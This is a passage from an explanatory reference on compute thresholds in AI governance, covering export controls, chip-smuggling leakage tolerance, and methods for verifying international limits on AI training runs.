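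The rule addresses some obvious forms of evasion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't escape it by spreading a customer's work across several sites. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and customers that train models on such a company's behalf. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the chip supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use.

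As ChinaTalk reads it, the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent compute there. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, and BIS will have to work out how to verify that the compute is used only for that purpose.

How well a threshold of 760 H100s works depends on the size of the training run it is meant to prevent. A customer just below it would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but about five months to reach 10^25 and 15 days to reach 10^24. The rule restricts customers by where they come from, not by what they are training, so a French or Brazilian company can rent as much as it likes. That suits a government trying to slow China, but a worldwide training cap would require checks on every large customer and, at 10^24 FLOP, on a great many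 small ones.

### Counting models above a fixed line

Any count of the models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is an estimate, because developers have largely stopped publishing their training compute. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is the closest available to a current figure for that threshold. There are fewer leading developers than leading models, since each developer trains several. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. ChinaTalk mentions an analysis that links leading models from four Chinese laboratories to Nvidia's recent chips. That makes nine developers, and some smaller ones have probably passed 10^25 FLOP as well.

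If the thresholds stay where they are, the number of models above them will rise steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90 per cent confidence. The number of new models above a fixed threshold also grows each year. The forecasters tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its ranges. This is mildly reassuring, although hardly any models passed 10^25 FLOP in those years.

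For a trigger threshold, a rising count is mainly a staffing problem. If an office can properly examine only 30 models a year and has to handle 150, it will examine them badly or let developers assess their own. For a training cap, the count indicates how many organisations have the chips and skill to break the cap. Neither count includes efficient models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

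### A line that follows the largest run

A regulator could set the threshold relative to the largest model at the time, for example at a tenth of its training compute. The largest known run is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that such a rule captures about 15 models a year, and that the number stays roughly steady. The regulator's workload would therefore not keep growing, as it would under a fixed threshold. A threshold at about a third of the largest run captures around seven models a year, and one at about a thirtieth captures 21 or 22. The ranges around these figures are wide.

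The drawback is that the threshold rises whether or not the models below it become safer. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it moves from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in twelve months. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need testing one year but not the next, even though the later model would be at least as capable and probably more so. One very large run by the leading company could also release dozens of competitors from their duties. And the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which the leading companies have stopped publishing.

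A threshold that rises with the largest training run makes sense if the purpose is to study the newest models with a fixed number of staff. It makes little sense for a ban, because the largest run would raise its own limit, and if some amount of compute is dangerous, it stays dangerous after someone else uses more.

### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to extend to every country, because otherwise only the cautious would stop. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

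Newer measurements fit the six-month figure fairly well. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best models with published weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities, where the best model with published weights came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

But these figures measure how quickly followers reach a point the leader has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's products and papers, and sometimes train on the leader's outputs. Once they catch up with a leader who has stopped, they have to make further advances on their own, which is probably slower. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. The pause might therefore provide more than six months before anything catastrophic happens, though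 nobody can say how much more.

The two-year estimate for the rest of the world is harder to check, but the amount of hardware there makes it plausible. If 18 per cent of the world's compute is outside the United States and China, the rest of the world had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for 31 simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP. American companies own part of that compute and would presumably obey their own government. A country without a large cluster could also build one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Once operating, a 100-megawatt site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about three months.

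A single outsider can undo a prohibition because it needs only a small fraction of the chips that members have agreed not to use, and it gains more as more of its competitors stop. It is also an obvious destination for researchers and investors who want to continue.

The outsider needs someone to sell it chips. If the members include the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, they could refuse, and a country that starts with nothing would then stay far behind. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to win over nearly every other state by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting a project that refuses to stop. Nobody has tried this approach, but it seems most credible for a cap at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, where the governments that matter are those with large clusters and those that host the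 supply chain, perhaps a dozen or two. At 10^24 FLOP, almost every country matters because 116 chips are enough to reach the cap.

A much smaller group of countries can achieve weaker goals. The European Union does not need China's agreement to require tests of any model sold in Europe, and the United States can restrict exports with the help of a few supplier countries.

### How many evaders it takes

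Now take the actors inside a rule. Suppose n of them could train a forbidden model and each has the same independent chance p of doing so undetected. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, ten capable actors give a 10 per cent chance of at least one forbidden model. A hundred give a 63 per cent chance, and a thousand make it practically certain. For a prohibition meant to ensure that nobody ever builds the model, this is the probability that matters, and it rises as the cap gets lower. A cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves a wide margin below the models that people fear most, but far more actors could violate it than could violate a cap of 10^26. Whoever sets the cap has to weigh that margin against the number of potential violators.

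The assumption of independence could fail in either direction. If inspectors catch one evader and the punishment is severe, others may give up. If somebody finds a reliable way to cheat, it may spread.

Under a trigger threshold, the same 1 per cent means that the regulator misses about one model in a hundred, however many developers there are. The loss is more serious if the missed model comes from the developer with the most to hide. That is more likely than chance, because a company whose tests went well has little reason to conceal them.

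When the aim is to slow a rival, the number of evaders matters much less than how much compute the rival can devote to a single AI model. ChinaTalk's model of the new American rule therefore counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

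## Calculating how much leakage a threshold can absorb

If 1 per cent of the world's AI chips escape a rule, they may allow one person to train a larger model than any known today, or a thousand people to each train a fairly small one. The formula below uses a short multiplication to distinguish these cases. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published model, and some of its inputs are little better than guesses.

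### The formula

evader's compute = world stock × leaked share × gathered share × efficiency × speed per chip × time

The world stock is measured in H100e and time in seconds. The gathered share is the fraction of the leak that the largest single holder controls. Efficiency times speed per chip is again 10^15 effective operations per second.

The rule holds as long as the result stays below the level that matters. For a training cap, that level can be the cap itself or the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous, which may be much higher. Rearranging the formula gives the leakage tolerance:

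leakage tolerance = level that matters ÷ (world stock × gathered share × efficiency × speed per chip × time)

The table shows how large the leak must be for a holder to reach each level. It is based on the stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and a 100-day run, in which each H100e performs 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Level that matters | H100e needed | One holder has the whole leak | Ten equal holders | 1,000 equal holders |
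|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 116 | 0.0006% | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,160 | 0.006% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11,600 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 58% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 116,000 | 0.6% | 6% | Out of reach |

Proposed caps span this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a cap. Scher and colleagues choose 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues choose 10^25. Aguirre chooses 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. A cap of 10^27 can absorb a leak a thousand times larger than a cap of 10^24 can.

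A leak of 1 per cent is 200,000 H100e. A single actor with all of them could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which exceeds all four caps and is more than three times the compute of Grok 4. The authorities would have to cut the leak by almost half to keep that actor within a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and by a factor of about 1,700 for a cap of 10^24.

### Concentrated and scattered leaks

Now suppose the same 200,000 chips are split among 1,000 holders with 200 each. Each holder can perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so all 1,000 could exceed a cap of 10^24. Six holders would have to pool their chips to exceed a cap of 10^25, and 58 would have to pool theirs to exceed 10^26.

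If 1,000 holders have 200,000 leaked chips between them, the average holding is 200 chips, even if one holder has 20,000 and can perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An official who knows only the total leak and the number of holders therefore can't tell whether a cap of 10^26 FLOP is safe.

Known smuggling cases vary widely in size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects indictments and press investigations of chips sent to China in breach of American export controls. Many sellers in China had only dozens of chips. One vendor described customers ordering 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. If those were H100s, a 100-day run would total roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP on one of the smaller orders and 1.7 × 10^25 on the larger one.

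Two alleged schemes were far bigger. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 141,000 H100e, and reporters found that about 111,000 H100e appeared to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Together they account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list. Either quantity would be enough for a training run of about 10^27 FLOP if one developer had all of it.

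Whether one developer did is a separate question. According to the Supermicro indictment, most of the servers went to China through a network of brokers, who may have sold them to many customers. A determined buyer can also order from dozens of sellers. Records of how chips left the legal market therefore reveal little about how many ended up in the same building, which is the number the formula uses.

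Smugglers have a financial reason to buy in bulk. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) compared two routes smugglers might use in 2025. In one, shell companies in several countries place many small orders with distributors. In the other, a few real cloud companies act as fronts and buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server makers. Grunewald and Aird roughly estimated that small orders would reduce the computing power a smuggler gets per dollar by about 20 per cent, and bulk orders by only 3 per cent. Bulk buyers face stricter vetting, but each one that passes can obtain far more chips. The paper's central forecasts of 1,500 and 14,000 chips for the year now look much too low, but the large alleged schemes are consistent with its view that fronts can move more chips than shell companies.

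For the upper end of the gathered share, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's AI chips may remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. They treat that number as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though the limit is loose because it assumes that one owner has every missing chip. A million H100s could perform 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

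### Tolerance under a prohibition

The column for one holder gives the tolerance of a rule meant to ensure that nobody ever trains with more than a certain amount of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the tolerance is 116 chips out of 20 million, and a world inventory that accurate is hard to imagine.

Scher and colleagues partly accept this. Their draft treaty requires approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP and bans it above 10^24. They expect that people could reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the higher one. A single H100 can indeed perform 10^22 FLOP in under four months. An evader with 16 chips would need two years to break the ban, so "impractical" is a fair description in that case, but it seems optimistic for an evader with 116 chips.

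The treaty's rule on existing models is weaker still. People may keep using models trained before the treaty and train them further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP. The owner of 15 H100s, one fewer than the treaty's limit for unregistered clusters, could exceed that amount in 77 days. The rule's tolerance for leakage is effectively zero, because someone can break it without any leaked chips.

But a violation of the cap wouldn't necessarily cause the harm the cap is meant to prevent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains its choice of thresholds in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It doesn't think today's models pose that danger, although many took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and it sets the cap low to leave a margin for error. A low cap is harder to enforce perfectly, but the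 margin makes imperfect enforcement less dangerous. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, the treaty could still serve its purpose after many violations at 10^24, and it could absorb a leak of 0.06 per cent in one holder's hands instead of 0.0006 per cent.

### Tolerance when the aim is to stay ahead

Export controls have a less strict goal. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as half of a strategy to widen the compute gap between the United States and China. The amount of compute that matters therefore depends on how much the leader has.

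A leak of 1 per cent of the world stock, or 200,000 H100e, equals much more than 1 per cent of any one laboratory's compute, because no laboratory uses anything like the whole stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e and xAI to 600,000 to 700,000. An evader with only the leaked chips would therefore have about an eighth of OpenAI's compute and about a third of xAI's.

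A laboratory with an eighth of the compute may also progress at more than an eighth of the speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In the main version, research speed at a given level of ability grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Gan assumes this relationship rather than measuring it, but some kind of diminishing return seems likely. Under this assumption, a rival with 1 per cent of the leader's compute moves at 10 per cent of the leader's speed, and one with an eighth moves at about 35 per cent.

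Under the same assumption, a government that wants to hold a rival to half the speed of its leading laboratory can tolerate the rival having up to a quarter of that laboratory's compute. With OpenAI as the benchmark, a quarter is 425,000 H100e, or about 2 per cent of the world stock. Holding the rival to a third of the speed lowers the limit to a ninth of the compute, or a little under 1 per cent of the stock. Both limits are hundreds of times larger than the leakage that a prohibition at 10^25 FLOP or below can tolerate.

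These figures assume a rival with no chips except the leaked ones, but China also makes and legally imports many others. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 make up about 3 per cent of the world stock but roughly a third of China's compute. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training capacity China acquired, with a median of 10 per cent. If a rival loses a third of its compute, the square-root assumption implies that its research slows by about 18 per cent. A slowdown of that size would be of some value to a government trying to stay ahead in a close race, but is unlikely to decide the outcome.

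There is no single point at which such a control fails. CNAS (2023) argues that even if Chinese laboratories can smuggle enough chips for large-scale training, enforcement still makes the chips more expensive and forces China to spend more to keep up. But this depends on the leader continuing to advance, because even a rival moving at a tenth of the speed will eventually catch a leader who has stopped.

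### Tolerance when the aim is to impose duties

For a trigger threshold, the formula measures the wrong thing. A regulator who wants safety tests from every developer of a powerful model cares about the share of risky models that go untested, and a developer can hide a model without hiding a chip, by reporting a false total. A more useful calculation is:

risky models missed = models covered × share missed × chance that a missed model is risky

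Suppose 30 models a year exceed the threshold, the regulator misses three of them, and one model in twenty has a serious fault that testing would reveal. If concealment is unrelated to risk, the regulator misses 0.15 faulty models a year, or about one every seven years. If hidden models are five times as likely to be faulty, it misses 0.75 a year, or three every four years, even though the share of models missed is still 10 per cent.

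Leaked chips matter less here because most developers want to sell their models, and it is hard to sell a model while hiding that it exists.

### Growth in the stock

If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a leak that stayed at 1 per cent would grow just as fast:

| Time | World stock (H100e) | 1% leak (H100e) | 100-day run by one holder | Leak that reaches 10^27 FLOP |
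|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 0.6% |
| One year later | 52 million | 520,000 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 0.2% |
| Two years later | 135 million | 1.4 million | 1.2 × 10^28 | 0.09% |
| Three years later | 350 million | 3.5 million | 3.0 × 10^28 | 0.03% |

An enforcement agency whose record stayed at 99 per cent would allow a secret run almost 18 times larger after three years. To keep the possible run from growing, the agency would have to improve its record to about 99.94 per cent. Growth in capacity could slow before then. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

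Rapid growth also helps the enforcer. In a year when the stock grows 2.6-fold, more than 60 per cent of the chips in use at the end are less than a year old. If governments track all new chips from the factory, the leak can't grow with the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

If the leak stayed at 200,000 H100e, its share of the stock would fall from 1 per cent to 0.06 per cent in three years. That would help a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, but it would not make a ban more effective, because the 200,000 chips could still perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A treaty can avoid this confusion by stating its tolerance as a number of chips rather than a share of the stock.

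Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a US–China agreement starting in 2029, depends on both kinds of tolerance. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects the two governments to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000 H100e based on the 2025 stock, or 3 million if the stock grows tenfold before the agreement starts. Rodriguez and Cox report in their summary of the plan that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects that the agreement allows. That is plausible while the transparent projects are advancing, but the plan also includes a pause at the frontier from 2035 to 2040, when a covert project could narrow the gap.

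Gan calculates how growth in compute affects a pause of this kind. In the example, the second-place country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to secretly catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so catching up takes only 5.7 months if the secret work begins two years in. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, even if neither country broke the agreement during those two years. The second-place country has a national supply of chips, and someone with a small leaked stock would take longer.

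### The weak inputs

The stock of chips and the speed per chip are known more precisely than the other inputs. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million were running, since new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that H100e figures come from chip specifications and that real performance can differ. These uncertainties might change the result by a factor of about two.

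Efficiency is less certain, mainly because a project uses compute for more than its final training run. If failed experiments and small trials take up four-fifths of the total, the evader needs five times as many chips and the tolerance is five times as large. But an evader who copies a published method can skip most of the experiments, so relying on this extra tolerance would be unwise.

A longer training run could change the result more. The 100-day run resembles a commercial schedule, in which a developer has to finish before its competitors, but a successful ban stops the competitors and so removes that pressure. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 116,000 H100s for 100 days, but about 16,000 for two years and 6,300 for five years, the length of the pause in Plan A. MIRI calls the two years that 16 H100s would need to reach its cap unprecedentedly long and possibly detectable, but concedes that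 inspectors probably can't monitor so small a cluster reliably. Each extra month adds to the risk that an employee talks or chips fail, but a government that has broken a treaty to build a weapon might well accept a two-year run.

The weakest input is the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. MIRI explains that scaling laws can't supply this figure because nobody has a dependable way to infer dangerous abilities from the error these laws predict. The laws also assume that methods and data stay the same, when both are improving quickly. Similarly, Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments may discover the number only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

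Together, these uncertainties are too large for the calculation to show whether an evader would have enough compute. In the example of the 1 per cent leak, suppose the largest holder has between a thousandth of the leaked compute and all of it, the run lasts between 100 days and two years, and the level that matters is between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The evader then has between 1/580 and 12,600 times the compute needed.

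The formula is useful for working out what someone must assume to call a leak safe, but it can't prove that the leak is safe. Under a cap of 10^27, calling a 1 per cent leak harmless means assuming that no holder will gather more than 58 per cent of the leaked chips for a 100-day run, or more than 8 per cent for a two-year run. Under a cap of 10^25, the limits are 0.6 per cent and 0.08 per cent. The 58 per cent assumption is reasonable if smugglers sell to many competing companies, but even then it is unreasonable to assume that no holder will gather more than 0.08 per cent, which is 160 chips.

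### When a harmless leak still ruins the rule

Governments respond to what they fear a rival has, and they can't directly observe the share of chips that has leaked, only how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten find that public information links 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to a known owner. They expect that a further search could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million. Those may all be doing ordinary work for small companies, but a government that assumes the worst has to treat them as one hidden cluster, and may abandon an agreement even though nobody has broken it.

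To rule out a secret 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.4 per cent of the 2025 stock, or all but 116,000 H100e. Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, so an outsider couldn't distinguish a 1 per cent leak from an error in the total. Inspectors with access to sales records should do much better, but Barnett notes that governments may refuse to open military data centres to them.

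Barnett also warns that states may stop trusting the monitoring of known chips, even if nobody has defeated it. Governments could respond by giving one another full access to everything their chips compute. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, which would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. Countries that keep the agreement would bear these burdens, while a successful cheat would go on using its hidden chips.

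In Gan's model, a pause lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As growing compute shortens the time available to respond, deterrence takes more monitoring. In the main example, the pause is worth supporting for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it leaves the countries with no reason to begin. At the original monitoring cost, joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the pause to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable. These durations depend on assumed payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. They would probably be shorter if the model included the security cost of letting a rival inspect sensitive sites.

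A rule can also put those who obey it at a disadvantage, most obviously when one country restrains its developers and another does not. In some of Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leading country's projects safer but raises the chance of a catastrophe worldwide. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up by building very capable but less safe systems. Something similar could happen inside an agreement if the leak were large enough to supply a serious competitor, because the agreement would slow only the countries that comply.

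MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that countries are more likely to adopt an agreement that they all trust and that has no loopholes. That is surely true, but arms control has rarely met that standard. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other. Nuclear inspectors also tolerate imperfect accounts, because they have decided in advance how large a discrepancy they must be able to detect.

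The parties to a chip agreement could do the same and decide how many unaccounted chips they will accept before anyone may demand an explanation. If they expect to uncover a secret run within 100 days, that number could be in the tens of thousands for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it would have to be below 116 for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A government could never be sure that its rival had so few unaccounted chips.

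## Whether large compute can be hidden or dispersed

A hundred chips are far easier to hide than a hundred thousand, mainly because they use far less electricity. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of 20,000 H100s at 25 megawatts before cooling, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which is roughly what an average American home uses. The table below applies this figure to clusters of different sizes. It assumes that buildings cost $12 million per megawatt, as in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and that chips cost $30,000 each, as in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025).

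| H100s | Largest 100-day run | Power before cooling | Building | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 10^24 FLOP | 0.15 MW | $1.7 million | $3.5 million |
| 1,000 | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.25 MW | $15 million | $30 million |
| 10,000 | 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 12.5 MW | $150 million | $300 million |
| 100,000 | 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 125 MW | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |

Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that 10 gigawatts would run recent Nvidia chips with a combined speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second. That equals the speed of about 10 million H100s, so the newer chips need about 1 megawatt to match 1,000 H100s. A secret project with up-to-date hardware would therefore be somewhat less conspicuous than the table suggests, and the difference will grow as chips improve.

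### What gives a large data centre away

Nearly all the power that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that satellites can detect this heat in infrared images, and can also spot cooling equipment and the movement of hardware. Foreign governments can also look for unexplained electricity use, surges in chip imports and unusual payments to chip suppliers. None of these methods requires the suspected country's permission.

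A large site is also hard to hide before it opens, because utilities, builders and equipment suppliers know about it years in advance, whether it uses grid power or generates its own. According to Epoch AI, American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and some developers build their own gas generation to avoid the wait.

Large AI projects are also harder to hide because they need many staff. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited in developers' technical papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A secret project could manage with fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering, but it would still need some who know what the machines are for.

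These signs are much more useful against a company than against a government, because a government that breaks a treaty controls the grid operator, the customs service and the building inspectors. Outsiders must then rely mostly on satellite images, spies and defectors. Wasil and colleagues concede that a state could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of power, and that energy readings may reveal only large violations. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as only a supplement, because a determined state could defeat them.

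Hiding a 125-megawatt site from other governments for years would be very difficult, but hiding a 12.5-megawatt site looks feasible for a state with plenty of heavy industry. A cluster of 116 H100s would fit in an ordinary commercial building and use no more power than a large street of houses, so a satellite is unlikely to find it.

### Checking known chips and finding unknown ones

Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to check what the declared chips are computing and establish that no large group of undeclared chips exists.

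Baker and colleagues divide the checking of declared chips into three questions: whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work complies with the rules, and whether the chips did anything else in the remaining time. An owner could lie about any of these, for instance by describing a forbidden training run as weather simulation, or by overstating how long a permitted run took and using the spare hours for something else.

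Finding undeclared chips is probably harder than detecting misuse of declared ones, since inspectors have no owner to interview and no records to audit. Baker and colleagues note that a sensible evader will choose whichever form of cheating inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching misuse of declared chips and a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret cluster, the overall chance of catching a cheat is about 40 per cent, and better monitoring of declared data centres would not raise it.

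### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. Three use technology and three rely on people.

| Layer | How it works | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Each chip keeps signed records of what it runs | No. Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | No. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
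| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and analysts check whether the declared work accounts for them | No. The analysis methods are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and for a reward | Yes, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes, with the same doubt |
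| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Yes, with the same doubt |

The technical layers still need much work, as chip security shows. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies similar to this kind of monitoring. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion, and the world now has many times that number of chips. Governments could avoid this problem by adding sensors and network taps to existing chips, but these observe the chips from outside and so leave a margin of error.

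Other researchers agree that the technology isn't ready but are fairly hopeful about how soon it could be. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect most methods to need years of research. They add that access can often substitute for technology, since foreign inspectors allowed into data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

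The technical layers alone would do little to find hidden chips, because a power meter in a declared building can't detect activity in an undeclared one. To fill this gap, Baker and colleagues propose that governments track each chip from the factory to its destruction, or that manufacturers make chips that stop working without regular approval. Neither measure covers the millions of ordinary chips that companies have already installed unless somebody finds those chips first, and for now the search for hidden clusters depends on people.

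### A system built for thousands of chips

Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 100 days perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so their system is suited to runs of about 10^25 FLOP and above. They suggest that raising this minimum to hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical.

Just 116 H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time. That is less than a tenth of the smallest activity the six layers are meant to catch. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would use about 0.1 per cent of the power, well within the error of any plausible sensor. The human layers would also be weaker, because a project of this size might need a dozen people instead of several hundred.

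The six layers are therefore much better evidence that governments could enforce a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, and it would be a mistake to cite them as evidence for a cap of 10^24. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and defend it by arguing that monitoring small clusters would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing. A government that wants the lower cap has to accept that intrusion or find another way to account for small groups of chips.

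### How many chips inspectors need to sample

Inspectors don't have to examine every declared chip. If a fraction f of the chips has taken part in a forbidden run, the chance that n random inspections catch at least one guilty chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

This is the earlier formula for missing chips, rearranged, and a simplified version of Shavit's calculation. With a stock of 20 million chips, a 90 per cent chance of detection requires the following numbers of inspections:

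| Fraction misused | Number of chips | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | about 230 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | about 4,600 |
| 0.0006% | 116 | about 400,000 |

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. If inspectors repeat their checks every 100 days, about 17 inspectors are needed to catch a training run on 10,000 chips. Catching a run on 116 chips takes about 1,450, five times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Employing that many would be expensive for an arms-control body but trivial compared with what companies spend on AI, so cost alone doesn't rule out a low cap. It would be harder to persuade countries to let that many inspectors in.

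The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a chip used in an illegal run will recognise it. The fingerprints in Shavit's scheme are snapshots of the model, which each chip saves at random times, about once every ten days. After a month, about 5 per cent of the chips in an illegal run would still have no snapshot, which raises the required number of inspections only slightly. A snapshot from early in a run does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore claims to catch only runs of at least twice the limit, though inspectors can compensate by setting their own limit at half the legal one.

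Inspectors also have to identify which training run a snapshot came from. The owner has to supply a record of the run, including its data and settings, and a computer that both sides trust repeats randomly chosen parts to check whether they give the same result. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of this test with forged records. If forgery worked half the time, inspectors would need twice as many samples. Shavit's scheme would also have to exempt some chips from keeping snapshots, because the same hardware runs climate models and other non-AI work, and nobody has a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI work.

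None of this helps with chips that are missing from the register, because inspectors draw their sample from it. For a run that uses only unregistered chips, f is zero, so 1 − (1 − f)^n is zero however large n becomes. More inspections would not find the run, and might leave everyone falsely reassured.

### When several layers are better than one

Several mediocre detection methods can together make a secret cluster hard to hide. If satellites, spies and whistleblowers each have a 60 per cent chance of exposing it, and the three are independent, the cluster escapes all of them with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore about 94 per cent.

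Multiplying each method's chance of missing a violation is valid only if every method could detect that violation and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Network taps and chip records, however good, don't raise the chance of finding an undeclared cluster. Methods that rely on people also tend to fail together. A government that restricts a project to a small group of loyal and closely watched staff protects itself against whistleblowers, interviews and foreign recruiters at once.

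Layers can also reinforce each other. Baker and colleagues note that tampering with chips on a large scale takes engineers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Defeating the technical layers therefore creates more potential witnesses. This is a good reason to expect the combined system to do better against a large conspiracy, though not a small one, than simple multiplication suggests.

### Training across several sites

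The chips used for training don't have to be in one building, although everything so far assumes that they are. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of multi-site training, one in which a large company links several of its own data centres and one in which volunteers pool their computers over the internet.

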